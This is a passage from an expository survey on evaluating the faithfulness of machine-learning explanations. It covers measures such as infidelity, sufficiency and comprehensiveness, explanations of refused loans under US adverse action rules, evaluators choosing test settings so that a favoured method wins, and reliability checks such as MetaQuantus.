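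El-Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to a real attack. They altered traffic to fool the detector, corrected any rule violations, and compared the explanations before and after. The most stable method, their version of DeepLIFT, had an average similarity of 0.452, where 1 means the explanation still pointed in the same direction. Some of that change is to be expected, because a faithful explanation should change when the detector's answer does, and at medium strength the attack still changed the answer about half the time after repair. Tolay's rule about unchanged predictions avoids that difficulty, but that study tested only small variations in ordinary traffic features, with no attacker searching for the most damaging one. Neither study tested an attack aimed at the explanation itself.

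## Explaining a refused loan: faithfulness measures that disagree

Two tests of faithfulness can disagree even when every altered input is realistic and every measurement is exact, because they may check different claims about the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study this problem for feature attributions and for rationales, which are explanations that pick out some features as important without scoring them. Their main example is a refused loan. Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so the choice of measure can affect which reasons an applicant is given.

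### Three measures and a small model

All three measures use a score $s$ that is higher when the model more strongly favours the output it gave. For a refused loan, a higher $s$ is therefore worse for the applicant, unlike a higher approval score from the bank in the earlier example.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats an attribution as a forecast. Suppose $\phi$ is the list of feature scores and the evaluator subtracts some amount $I$ from the input $x$. The attribution then forecasts that the model's score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, which is each feature's score times the change in that feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast over a distribution $\mu$ of changes that the evaluator chooses:

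$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower infidelity is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for text, apply to a rationale $R$:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here $x^{R}$ is the input with only the features in $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them. Lower sufficiency is better because it means the selected features alone support most of the score. If the score drops sharply when those features are deleted, comprehensiveness is high, which is also better. To apply either measure to an attribution, the evaluator takes the attribution's $k$ highest-ranked features as the rationale.

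Now take a made-up model with three features, each equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. Feature 1 is a missed credit card payment, feature 2 is an unpaid phone bill, and feature 3 is a high level of debt. The refusal score is

$$s(x)=0.1+0.6\max(x_1,x_2)+0.2\,x_3 ,$$

so one missed payment does as much damage as two. An applicant with all three features scores 0.9.

| Explanation | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
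|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Card payment and phone bill | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Card payment and debt | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The missed card payment is a better explanation than the debt by sufficiency, because it accounts for most of the score on its own, but a worse one by comprehensiveness, because deleting it changes nothing while the missed phone bill is still there. The measures still disagree when the explanation can include two features. The card payment and the debt together have the best sufficiency, but the two missed payments have the best comprehensiveness.

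Shanklin and colleagues call this rank non-equivalence. Two measures $F$ and $F'$ are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score and some input, there are two explanations $e$ and $e'$ such that $F$ rates $e$ as more faithful and $F'$ rates $e'$ as more faithful. A single reversal is enough, so rank non-equivalence does not show how often two measures disagree in practice. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent in all three pairings. The proof uses one model with four features and three attributions, and each measure ranks a different attribution first. Adding a feature never lowers that model's score, so the result does not depend on an unusual model.

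The infidelity ranking can also reverse when the evaluator chooses a different distribution of changes, even if neither choice is a mistake. Consider the attributions (0.6, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.2) for the refused applicant. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, each with equal chance, the score falls by 0 for either missed payment and by 0.2 for the third feature. The attribution (0.6, 0, 0.2) is wrong by 0.6 about the card payment, so its infidelity is 0.36 ÷ 3 = 0.12, while (0, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0. If the evaluator always removes the two missed payments together, the score falls by 0.6, so (0.6, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0 and (0, 0, 0.2) has 0.36. The Shapley values for this applicant, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), have an infidelity of 0.06 when the evaluator removes features singly and 0 when it removes the two missed payments together.

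### Three choices behind each measure

Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices. An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. They write this as a "faithfulness functional",

$$\mathrm{Faith}_\Sigma(e;x,s)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr],$$

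where $\nu$ is the distribution from which the evaluator draws each comparison $\omega$, $\ell$ is the judgement, and $\mathcal A$ is the rule for combining judgements. Both $\nu$ and $\ell$ may depend on the explanation $e$. Larger values always mean greater faithfulness, so measures for which lower is better have their signs flipped. A particular choice of all three components is a specification, $\Sigma$. For infidelity, the comparisons are the changes $I$, the judgement is minus the squared error of the forecast, and the rule is to take the mean. The two infidelity tests of the refused applicant differ only in their comparisons.

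Some restrictions keep the three components separate. The evaluator may not query the model to pick the comparisons. The judgement may use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. When each judgement is a single number, improving one must never lower the total. Remove-and-retrain falls outside the framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

The study rewrites eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten measure ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

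| Measure | Comparison | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Feature scores predict the change in the model's score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all sets the same size | Sets with higher feature scores cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | Score drops | One comparison |
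| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features altered step by step | Score drops quickly | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Random noise added to top-ranked features | Score changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored to a blurred input | Score rises quickly | Mean |
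| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random noise added to the other features | Score stays the same | Mean |

Comprehensiveness rewards an explanation only when the refusal score drops, but the prediction gap on important features rewards a change in either direction. Suppose the applicant has a steady job, which lowers the refusal score. Altering the job would raise the score, so the prediction gap would reward an explanation that lists it, even though nobody could sensibly give a steady job as a reason for the refusal.

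Apart from faithfulness correlation, the measures that make several comparisons all average the results, which can hide a rare but serious failure. An evaluator who expects an adversary could instead report the worst comparison and still satisfy the framework's restrictions.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why there are so many measures of faithfulness. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do with fairness. They may share one idea that leaves details open until somebody has a particular use in mind. Or they may all be trying to measure the same quantity with methods that are prone to different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second view, that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". All eight measures check an explanation against the model's outputs, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation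 claims. For example, a rationale that consists of the words "card payment" doesn't specify whether the model needed the card payment or whether the card payment was enough.

This is convincing for the eight measures, but they share a standard partly because the framework admits only measures that evaluate an explanation by the model's outputs. Someone who believes that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a rival idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a view is possible and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure and explanation they cover.

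### What US lenders must disclose

If what counts as a faithful explanation depends on its use, a legal duty to explain should help to define it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a US creditor that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that either gives the principal reasons or tells applicants that they have a right to receive them. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may give only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason.

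These rules favour faithfulness over plausibility. A lender whose system marks people down for the age of their car has to give "age of automobile" as the reason, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. But the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and it need not explain how or why any factor counted. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

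The rules also don't require a particular method for selecting the reasons. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for lenders that use scoring systems. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, either that of applicants at or just above the pass mark or that of all applicants. Lenders may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either.

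These two methods can disagree even on a simple scorecard, and a lender could lawfully send a notice based on either. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 20 for payment history. Applicants who barely pass average 25 for income and 35 for history. Compared with them, the applicant is 5 points short on income and 15 short on history, so the main reason for refusal is payment history. All applicants average 40 for income and 30 for history. Compared with that average, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 10 short on history, so the main reason is income.

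The duty to give accurate reasons has survived recent changes to the rules. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with one on sample forms for adverse action notices. The withdrawals did not change the statute or the official interpretation. In April 2026 the agency issued a rule that removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. The summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also lists narrower rules on discouraging applicants and new limits on special credit programmes, but no change to notices. GAO's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. Two organisations sued over the rule on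 29 October. The three changes they challenge, as described in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), don't concern notices either.

With the effects test gone, notices may matter more. Shanklin and colleagues explain that notices are partly meant to discourage direct discrimination by making lenders state their grounds. That only works if the stated grounds are the real ones. A separate rule of May 2026 makes checking across lenders harder, because it drops the reasons for refusals from the required data on small business loans.

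Other rules add to the notice but don't specify how to choose the reasons. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework in November 2026 for examining banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.

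### How one bank's procedure ranks reasons

In 2022 Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons in a notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues chose it as their example because it came from industry. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, so several measures of credit history might become one factor. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve.

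The comparison uses baseline Shapley values (B-Shap), which work like other Shapley values except that an "absent" factor takes its value from the reference profile. The score is the log-odds of default, $\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$ for a default probability $p$. The factors with the largest average contributions become the reasons in the notice.

Nair and colleagues presented this as a way to generate notices, but any rule for choosing the best notice also contains a view of what makes a notice good. Shanklin and colleagues work out that view. If a notice $N$ names $k$ factors, its faithfulness is

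$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D\sim\kappa}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Bigr).$$

The evaluator draws a group of factors $D$, replaces them with the reference values, and records how far the score falls and what share of the notice's reasons are in the group. For a good notice, larger shares go with larger falls. The study proves that ranking notices of a fixed length by this correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the average B-Shap contribution of the factors they name.

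The weights $\kappa$ determine how much each group counts. With $m$ factors in all,

$$\kappa(D)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)} .$$

With four factors, for example, each single factor and each group of three gets twice the weight of each pair. These weights follow from the Shapley formula. Regulation B doesn't mention them, so the bank has to justify them another way.

### What the setting can settle

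Shanklin and colleagues say that three kinds of consideration can justify a choice. Explanatory considerations come from what the notice is meant to explain, institutional ones from the rules about its content, and normative ones from its purposes. They apply these to two choices in the procedure, which reference profile to use and how to treat factors that interact.

All three kinds support a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused a loan it could have approved, so it is natural to compare the applicant with someone the lender would have approved. One of the methods in the official interpretation uses applicants at or just above the pass mark. Notices are also meant to educate applicants, who learn more from their gap to the threshold than from their gap to someone far above it. Nair and colleagues discuss several references, including the nearest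 point on the boundary between approval and refusal, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

The law permits a reference near the threshold but does not require one, because the official interpretation equally accepts a comparison with all applicants, many of whom may be well above or below the threshold. The main argument for using a reference near the threshold is that it serves the purpose of educating applicants.

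Refusals are harder to explain when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four adverse factors. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit limits together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice listing the two largest reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

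Suppose this applicant's log-odds are 2, a default probability of 88%, and the lender approves anyone below 20%. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, correcting it would lower the probability to 12%, and the applicant would get the loan. Removing only the late payments would lower it to 27%, and removing only the inquiries would lower it to 38%. Removing both would lower it to 3%, so the notice does show a way to get approved, but it takes two changes instead of one. The notice also gives the applicant no reason to check the credit use figure. In Colorado, the applicant will soon be able to see that figure among the data, but will still have to guess that it matters.

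The standard measures don't agree about this applicant either. If deleting a factor means replacing it with the reference value, the best pair by sufficiency is the late payments and the inquiries, because these two alone keep 5.5 of the 9.5 points that separate the applicant from the reference. The best pair by comprehensiveness is the late payments and either of the interacting factors, because replacing those two lowers the log-odds by 7. An auditor who used only sufficiency would therefore approve the bank's notice, even though a different notice would score higher on comprehensiveness.

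Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each appears to have no effect. The missed card payment and the unpaid phone bill in the earlier model work this way. Together they account for 0.6 of the refusal score, but a notice based on single corrections would list only the debt, which accounts for 0.2.

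Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of interactions open. Splitting joint effects avoids counting the same effect several times, which is an advantage if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. Regulation B does not define the term that way, and since a notice contains no numbers, the applicant never sees the shares. The two methods in the official interpretation don't help much, because they assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a traditional scorecard but not of a model in which factors interact. The study does not test whether B-Shap notices are "substantially similar" to the results of either method. It also leaves the bank's choice of correlation and its way of judging each comparison to future work.

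### Other views of the disagreement

Some researchers draw harsher conclusions from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues which found that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Unreliability cannot explain the disagreement over the missed payments, because that model's formula is fully known and every calculation is exact. But it could explain part of the disagreement on real models, where deleting features can create out-of-distribution inputs. The two views are compatible, because an evaluator can choose the right claim to test and still test it badly. Shanklin and colleagues do not estimate how much real disagreement comes from each source. One way to find out would be to fix the specification, estimate it by several procedures, and see whether the results converge.

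*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is much more optimistic. It combines ten measures in one framework and argues that a single explanation can be the best on all of them, which would make it a substitute for ground truth. The paper then trains a neural network to approximate this ideal explanation, and reports the highest overall faithfulness across the ten measures on 12 tasks.

The argument assumes that some attribution gives feature scores whose sums over sets of features correlate as well as possible with the effects of removing those sets, whichever sets the evaluator picks. No such attribution exists for the small loan model. Removing the phone bill alone changes nothing, while removing the debt alone lowers the refusal score by 0.2, so if the evaluator picks these two sets, the debt must have the higher feature score. But removing the card payment and the debt together lowers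 the refusal score by 0.2, while removing the card payment and the phone bill together lowers it by 0.6, so if the evaluator picks these two sets instead, the phone bill must have the higher feature score.

Guo and colleagues' framework also replaces infidelity's squared error with a correlation, which ignores the overall size of the feature scores. When the refused applicant's features are removed one at a time, the attributions (0, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.8) both correlate perfectly with the true effects, but their infidelities under the original formula are 0 and 0.12. A network trained this way may still produce better explanations than existing methods, but a lender cannot tell from a high average over ten measures whether the reasons in its notice are right.

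Azzolin and colleagues, whom Shanklin and colleagues also cite, question whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal", at least for graph neural networks, which process data about linked items. Both groups recommend choosing a measure's settings to suit the task. A US lender can't give up on faithfulness, because the law requires accurate reasons for a refusal.

A lender can record its specification and the justification for it, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend. For a notice, the record would include the reference profile, how features are grouped into factors and how interactions are treated. Applicants would learn none of this from a letter listing four factor names, so the record would be useful mainly to auditors and regulators. It would be most useful if the lender had to fix these choices before seeing the reasons they produce, since otherwise it could pick the least embarrassing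 notice.

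## Choosing the test settings so that a chosen method wins

Anyone who tests an explanation method has to choose the test's settings, and without ground truth nobody can prove that a choice was wrong. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats the evaluator as an adversary who exploits this freedom by changing only the settings, and only to ones that other researchers commonly use.

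### What a deletion test leaves open

A deletion test on images leaves several settings to the evaluator. One is how many pixels to remove at each step. Removing a few at a time is very slow and can provoke abnormal responses from the network, while removing many at once gives a coarse curve. Another is what to replace the removed pixels with. Black may be acceptable for photographs, but it changes almost nothing in an image whose background is already black. The evaluator must also choose how to reduce the curve to one number, usually the area under it or a correlation between the feature scores and the model's output.

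The remaining setting is normalisation, or rescaling the feature scores before the test. It affects the area only if it changes the order of the pixels, for instance by dropping minus signs. Scale matters more for measures that use the size of the scores as well as their order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such measures can penalise a method merely because its scores remove a different amount of information from the text, and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

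Wickstrøm and colleagues use handwritten digits to show how a single setting can affect a comparison. They compared LRP with Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that only queries the model) and Saliency (another name for the Gradients method). The numbers are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

| Method | Removed pixels replaced by noise | Removed pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
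| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP ranks last when the replacement is noise but first when it is blurring, where it leads by almost the same margin as Saliency did with noise. Both replacements are common in published work, so a paper that reported only one column would look normal.

### Two ways to cheat

Wickstrøm and colleagues define two forms of manipulation. Let $F(e_m;a)$ be the quality score of method $m$'s explanation under settings $a$, with higher values better, and let $A$ be the set of permitted settings. An evaluator who wants to favour one method alone looks for

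$$\max_{a\in A}F(e_m;a),$$

and one who wants to favour it against its rivals looks for

$$\max_{a\in A}\Bigl[F(e_m;a)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F(e_{m'};a)\Bigr].$$

The second search can succeed even when the favoured method gets a worse score, as long as its rivals suffer more.

The permitted set contained three step sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blurring) and normalisation on or off, which makes 18 combinations. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried them on digits, pictures of clothing and chest X-rays with a small network, and on ImageNet photographs with a larger one.

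Choosing settings to favour one method alone cut every area by at least 66%. For example, Saliency's area on the X-rays fell from 23.28 to 4.23. These drops overstate the improvement, because the area seems to count every step as one unit wide, so doubling the step size roughly halves it. In one of the digit comparisons, all three methods' areas fell by about 52% and their order stayed the same. Such a change would mislead a reader who compared the new number with one from another paper, but it doesn't make a method look better than rivals tested in the same way.

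The search against rivals is the more serious threat. The table shows which method had the best score after each attempt.

| Images | Usual settings | Favouring LRP | Favouring Saliency | Favouring Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| Clothing | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest X-rays | LRP | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
| Photographs | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

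The favoured method was already in the lead in four of the 12 attempts, and manipulation produced a new winner in three of the other eight. On the X-rays any of the three methods could win, but on the clothing and the photographs Saliency always stayed ahead. Still, favouring Kernel SHAP on the photographs narrowed its gap with Saliency from 3% to 0.6%, which many readers would call a draw. The search covered only 18 combinations and always used the area, so a determined evaluator could probably manipulate the results more successfully.

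In the extreme case, the test reproduces the method it is evaluating. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that if the inputs are altered in a suitable way, the prediction gap on important features matches SHAP or LIME exactly, which gives that method a perfect score. The overlap is milder when the test replaces removed features with the same neutral value that the method used as its baseline. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) avoids this by filling removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, because the standard versions of Integrated Gradients in its comparison use black as their baseline.

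In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) found that measures comparing a heatmap with an annotated region leave the evaluator several choices, although Wickstrøm and colleagues had expected such measures to be harder to manipulate because they usually have one setting or none. The evaluator can mark the object by its full area, its outline, a box or a point, and can use the whole heatmap or only its strongest pixels. Switching between these two heatmap options changed which kind of marking fitted best for one of four explanation methods on simple artificial images and for three of the four on chest scans. On the chest scans, the rankings from the two options had a correlation of −0.17.

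### Averaging over the settings

Since no setting is known to be correct, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose using them all. Their Mean Resilience Rank sorts the $M$ methods at every permitted setting, gives 0 to the lowest score and $M-1$ to the highest, and averages:

$$r_m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}.$$

For areas under a deletion curve, a lower rank is better. Here is an invented example with three methods and four settings.

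| Setting | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, 28 pixels per step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform noise, 56 pixels per step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Blurring, 28 pixels per step | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blurring, 56 pixels per step | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean Resilience Rank | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Method B wins because it never ranks below second. An evaluator who preferred A could have reported only the noise settings, but using the average prevents this.

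In the real experiment, LRP had the best average over all four image collections (0.29), followed by Kernel SHAP (0.31) and Saliency (0.41). Saliency came last overall even though it won on three of the collections at the usual settings. The difference between LRP and Kernel SHAP is too small to mean much, and some of the published figures are puzzling. For example, LRP's average on the clothing images is 0.33 with no spread, which should mean that it came second at every setting, but it came last at the usual ones.

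The remedy fails if the evaluator also picks the permitted set. Suppose A's supporter adds Gaussian noise at both step sizes, and the ranks match those for uniform noise. A now averages 0.17 and B 0.22, so A wins. The addition seems reasonable, since Wickstrøm and colleagues' own set has two kinds of noise and only one of blurring. They acknowledge that a badly chosen set can make manipulation worse.

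They also acknowledge that the ranks depend on which methods are compared, and this too can be abused. For example, we can add a method D to the original four settings that ranks just behind A with noise and last with blurring. B then drops to third place in both noise rows, and A wins by 0.19 to 0.25, although A and B have not changed.

Another defence is to register the settings in advance. The evaluator files a dated record of the data, methods, measures and settings before running the test, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. This prevents the evaluator from searching for favourable settings after seeing the results, and takes far less computing than running every combination. But an evaluator can run the search privately and then register the winning settings. Registration also doesn't fix a poor setting, so an honest evaluator who registers black squares for images with black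 backgrounds will still get a worthless result.

The two defences work better together. Someone with no stake in the outcome could fix the permitted settings and the list of methods beforehand, and the evaluator could then publish the score at every setting as well as the average. The evaluator will already have these scores, and readers who think noise has too much weight can recalculate the average. A less demanding reporting checklist by Sarpong and Commey calls for at least one measure of faithfulness, at least one of stability and the result of at least one sanity check. An evaluator could follow it and still try ten measures and report only the most favourable.

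### Explanations that ought to fail

Choosing settings honestly does not help if the measure itself is bad. A simple way to check a measure is to test it on explanations known to be worthless. The *User guidelines* of Quantus, a software library of such measures, recommend including a random explanation for this purpose.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked nine real explanation methods alongside three worthless ones: random pixel scores, the output of an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 14 measures, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and on 2,000 smaller pictures with one. No faithfulness measure put all three worthless explanations near the bottom every time. The deletion test gave the random scores a good rank with one type of network. Another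 measure, which checks that the model's confidence rises as more important features are added, ranked the blob best on one image collection and worst on the other.

Random scores probably do well in a deletion test because scattered gaps produce out-of-distribution inputs. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random deletion to show this effect, and concluded that isolated pixels and lost information both lower the score.

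A worthless explanation can deserve a good score on some measures. The blob never changes, so it rightly scored best on two measures of robustness. Random scores did well on tests that scramble the network's parameters and check that the explanation changes, because random scores always change. Stassin and colleagues note that any method with enough randomness could wrongly pass these tests.

Random controls now appear in applied work too. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares deletion in order of importance with deletion in random order for 30 products' sales histories, drawn at random from 174,685, and tests the difference for statistical significance. The attributions clearly beat random order, but this is a weak test because an explanation can pass it while leaving out the most important feature. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025)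 uses a harder control. It includes explanations that a published attack has manipulated to hide what the model does, which a good measure should score below the correct ones.

### Reliability checks from psychology

Psychologists have long had to judge tests of things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. They distinguish validity, whether a test measures what it is supposed to, from reliability, whether it gives consistent results. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied this distinction to measures of faithfulness, because checking reliability doesn't require ground truth.

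They trained one network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its outputs on 10,000 test images with four methods, plus an edge detector as a control. They scored the explanations by deleting the most relevant pixels first, by deleting the least relevant first, and by correlating each pixel's relevance score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. They ran each test twice, once replacing pixels with the average colour and once with random colours.

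One check asks whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha expresses this as

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. Even that figure owed something to the edge detector, which the measures ranked more consistently than the real methods. Without it, the highest value was 0.37.

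Even a perfect measure could rank methods differently on different images, because one method may explain frogs better and another may explain trucks better. Tomsett and colleagues did find that scores depended on the class of image. A low alpha is therefore good evidence that an average ranking won't predict which explanation is better for the next image, but weaker evidence that the measure is faulty.

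They also found that when they deleted the most relevant pixels first, the winning method changed with the replacement colour. When they deleted the least relevant first, the edge detector was among the best, although it doesn't use the network at all. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information that the network uses. The measures also agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between the single-pixel measure and deletion of the most relevant pixels ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method.

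These results come from one network and one task, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only as proof that measures *can* be unreliable. They advise people to repeat the checks on their own data and model, and to work out how someone might trick a measure before relying on it. A follow-up, *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), changes how the network is trained, rather than the measures, to make the rankings more consistent.

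### MetaQuantus

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) turned such checks into a standard procedure called MetaQuantus, which changes the input or the network's parameters and tests how the measure's results change. A minor change, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, leaves the prediction the same, so the results should hardly change. A disruptive change alters the prediction, so the results should change clearly.

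The procedure computes four numbers between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Two come from a statistical test of whether the measure's scores shifted. The scores should shift only after a disruptive change. The third number is the share of explanation methods that keep their place in the ranking after a minor change, and the fourth is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive change. The overall score is the average of the four.

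Hedström and colleagues tested ten measures from five families on four image collections. On ImageNet, the deletion test came first with 0.698 and faithfulness correlation came last with 0.480. The scores from measures that compare a heatmap with an annotated region changed little under disruption, probably because a scattered heatmap still falls on an object that fills most of the picture.

After a minor change, faithfulness correlation kept methods at the same rank little more often than chance. On ImageNet, with three methods, it kept 33% to 34% of them in place, and random ranking would have kept 33%. On handwritten digits, with six methods, it kept 19%, compared with 17% by chance. The deletion test kept about 71% in place on ImageNet but only 30% on the digits. These are rankings for single images, and averages over many images may be steadier. Single-image rankings still matter because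 a loan applicant or a patient receives only one explanation.

The overall score can also mislead. To check the procedure, Hedström and colleagues invented a measure that returns the same scores whatever the model, input or explanation. It got 1 on both numbers for minor changes and 0 on both for disruptive ones, which averages 0.5. That is higher than faithfulness correlation's score on ImageNet, so anyone who chose by the overall score would prefer a measure that ignores the explanation. Reports should include all four numbers, because the two zeros show that the measure doesn't respond to disruptive changes.

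MetaQuantus can also help to choose settings. Hedström and colleagues used it to test faithfulness correlation with 12 combinations of replacement and number of pixels, and found little difference in the overall score. This is consistent with the manipulation results, which three of the same researchers published a year later, because a measure can be equally reliable at two settings and still rank a different method first at each. A good MetaQuantus score therefore doesn't prevent an evaluator from choosing settings that make a preferred method win.

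Hedström and colleagues caution that reliability does not establish validity. Establishing validity requires explanations whose faithfulness is known beforehand. Causal diagnosticity, a test for measures of written explanations, is meant to provide them.

### Measures that repeat each other

An evaluator can report several measures to look thorough, but the extra measures add little if they all measure the same thing. Stassin and colleagues compared the rankings from their 14 measures using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of methods and −1 when they disagree on every pair. They called two measures potentially redundant if $\tau$ was above 0.9, which means the rankings agreed on more than 95% of pairs.

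The two pairs that qualified were sparseness and complexity, which both describe how concentrated the scores are ($\tau$ between 0.94 and 1), and the largest and average change in an explanation when the input is altered slightly ($\tau$ between 0.88 and 1). No two faithfulness measures were even significantly correlated on every network and collection. The replacement colour is part of the reason. Changing it altered the ranking considerably for most faithfulness measures, and for the deletion test some values of $\tau$ between two colours were below 0.2. Only a version that removes square patches stayed above 0.85. Stassin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several replacements.

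A measure may also fail to distinguish between methods. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared explanations for models that read documents, found almost no statistically significant differences between methods on one task when using infidelity and a monotonicity measure. Ranking the methods by either measure on that task would have been close to random.

A dishonest evaluator can also exploit redundant measures. If a method's scores are concentrated and barely change, the evaluator could announce that it wins on four measures, even though two of them would have shown the same thing and none of them assesses faithfulness.

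## Small changes to an image that change its explanation

Even a deletion test with fairly chosen settings doesn't measure what happens when somebody tampers with the input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice can produce a very different heatmap while leaving the network's prediction the same. Baniecki and Biecek credit them with the first adversarial attack on an explanation method. In medicine, a doctor might use a tumour classifier's heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy, and an altered image could move the bright area elsewhere. The doctor would have no reason to be suspicious, because the diagnosis would still be "malignant".

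### Two experiments on photographs

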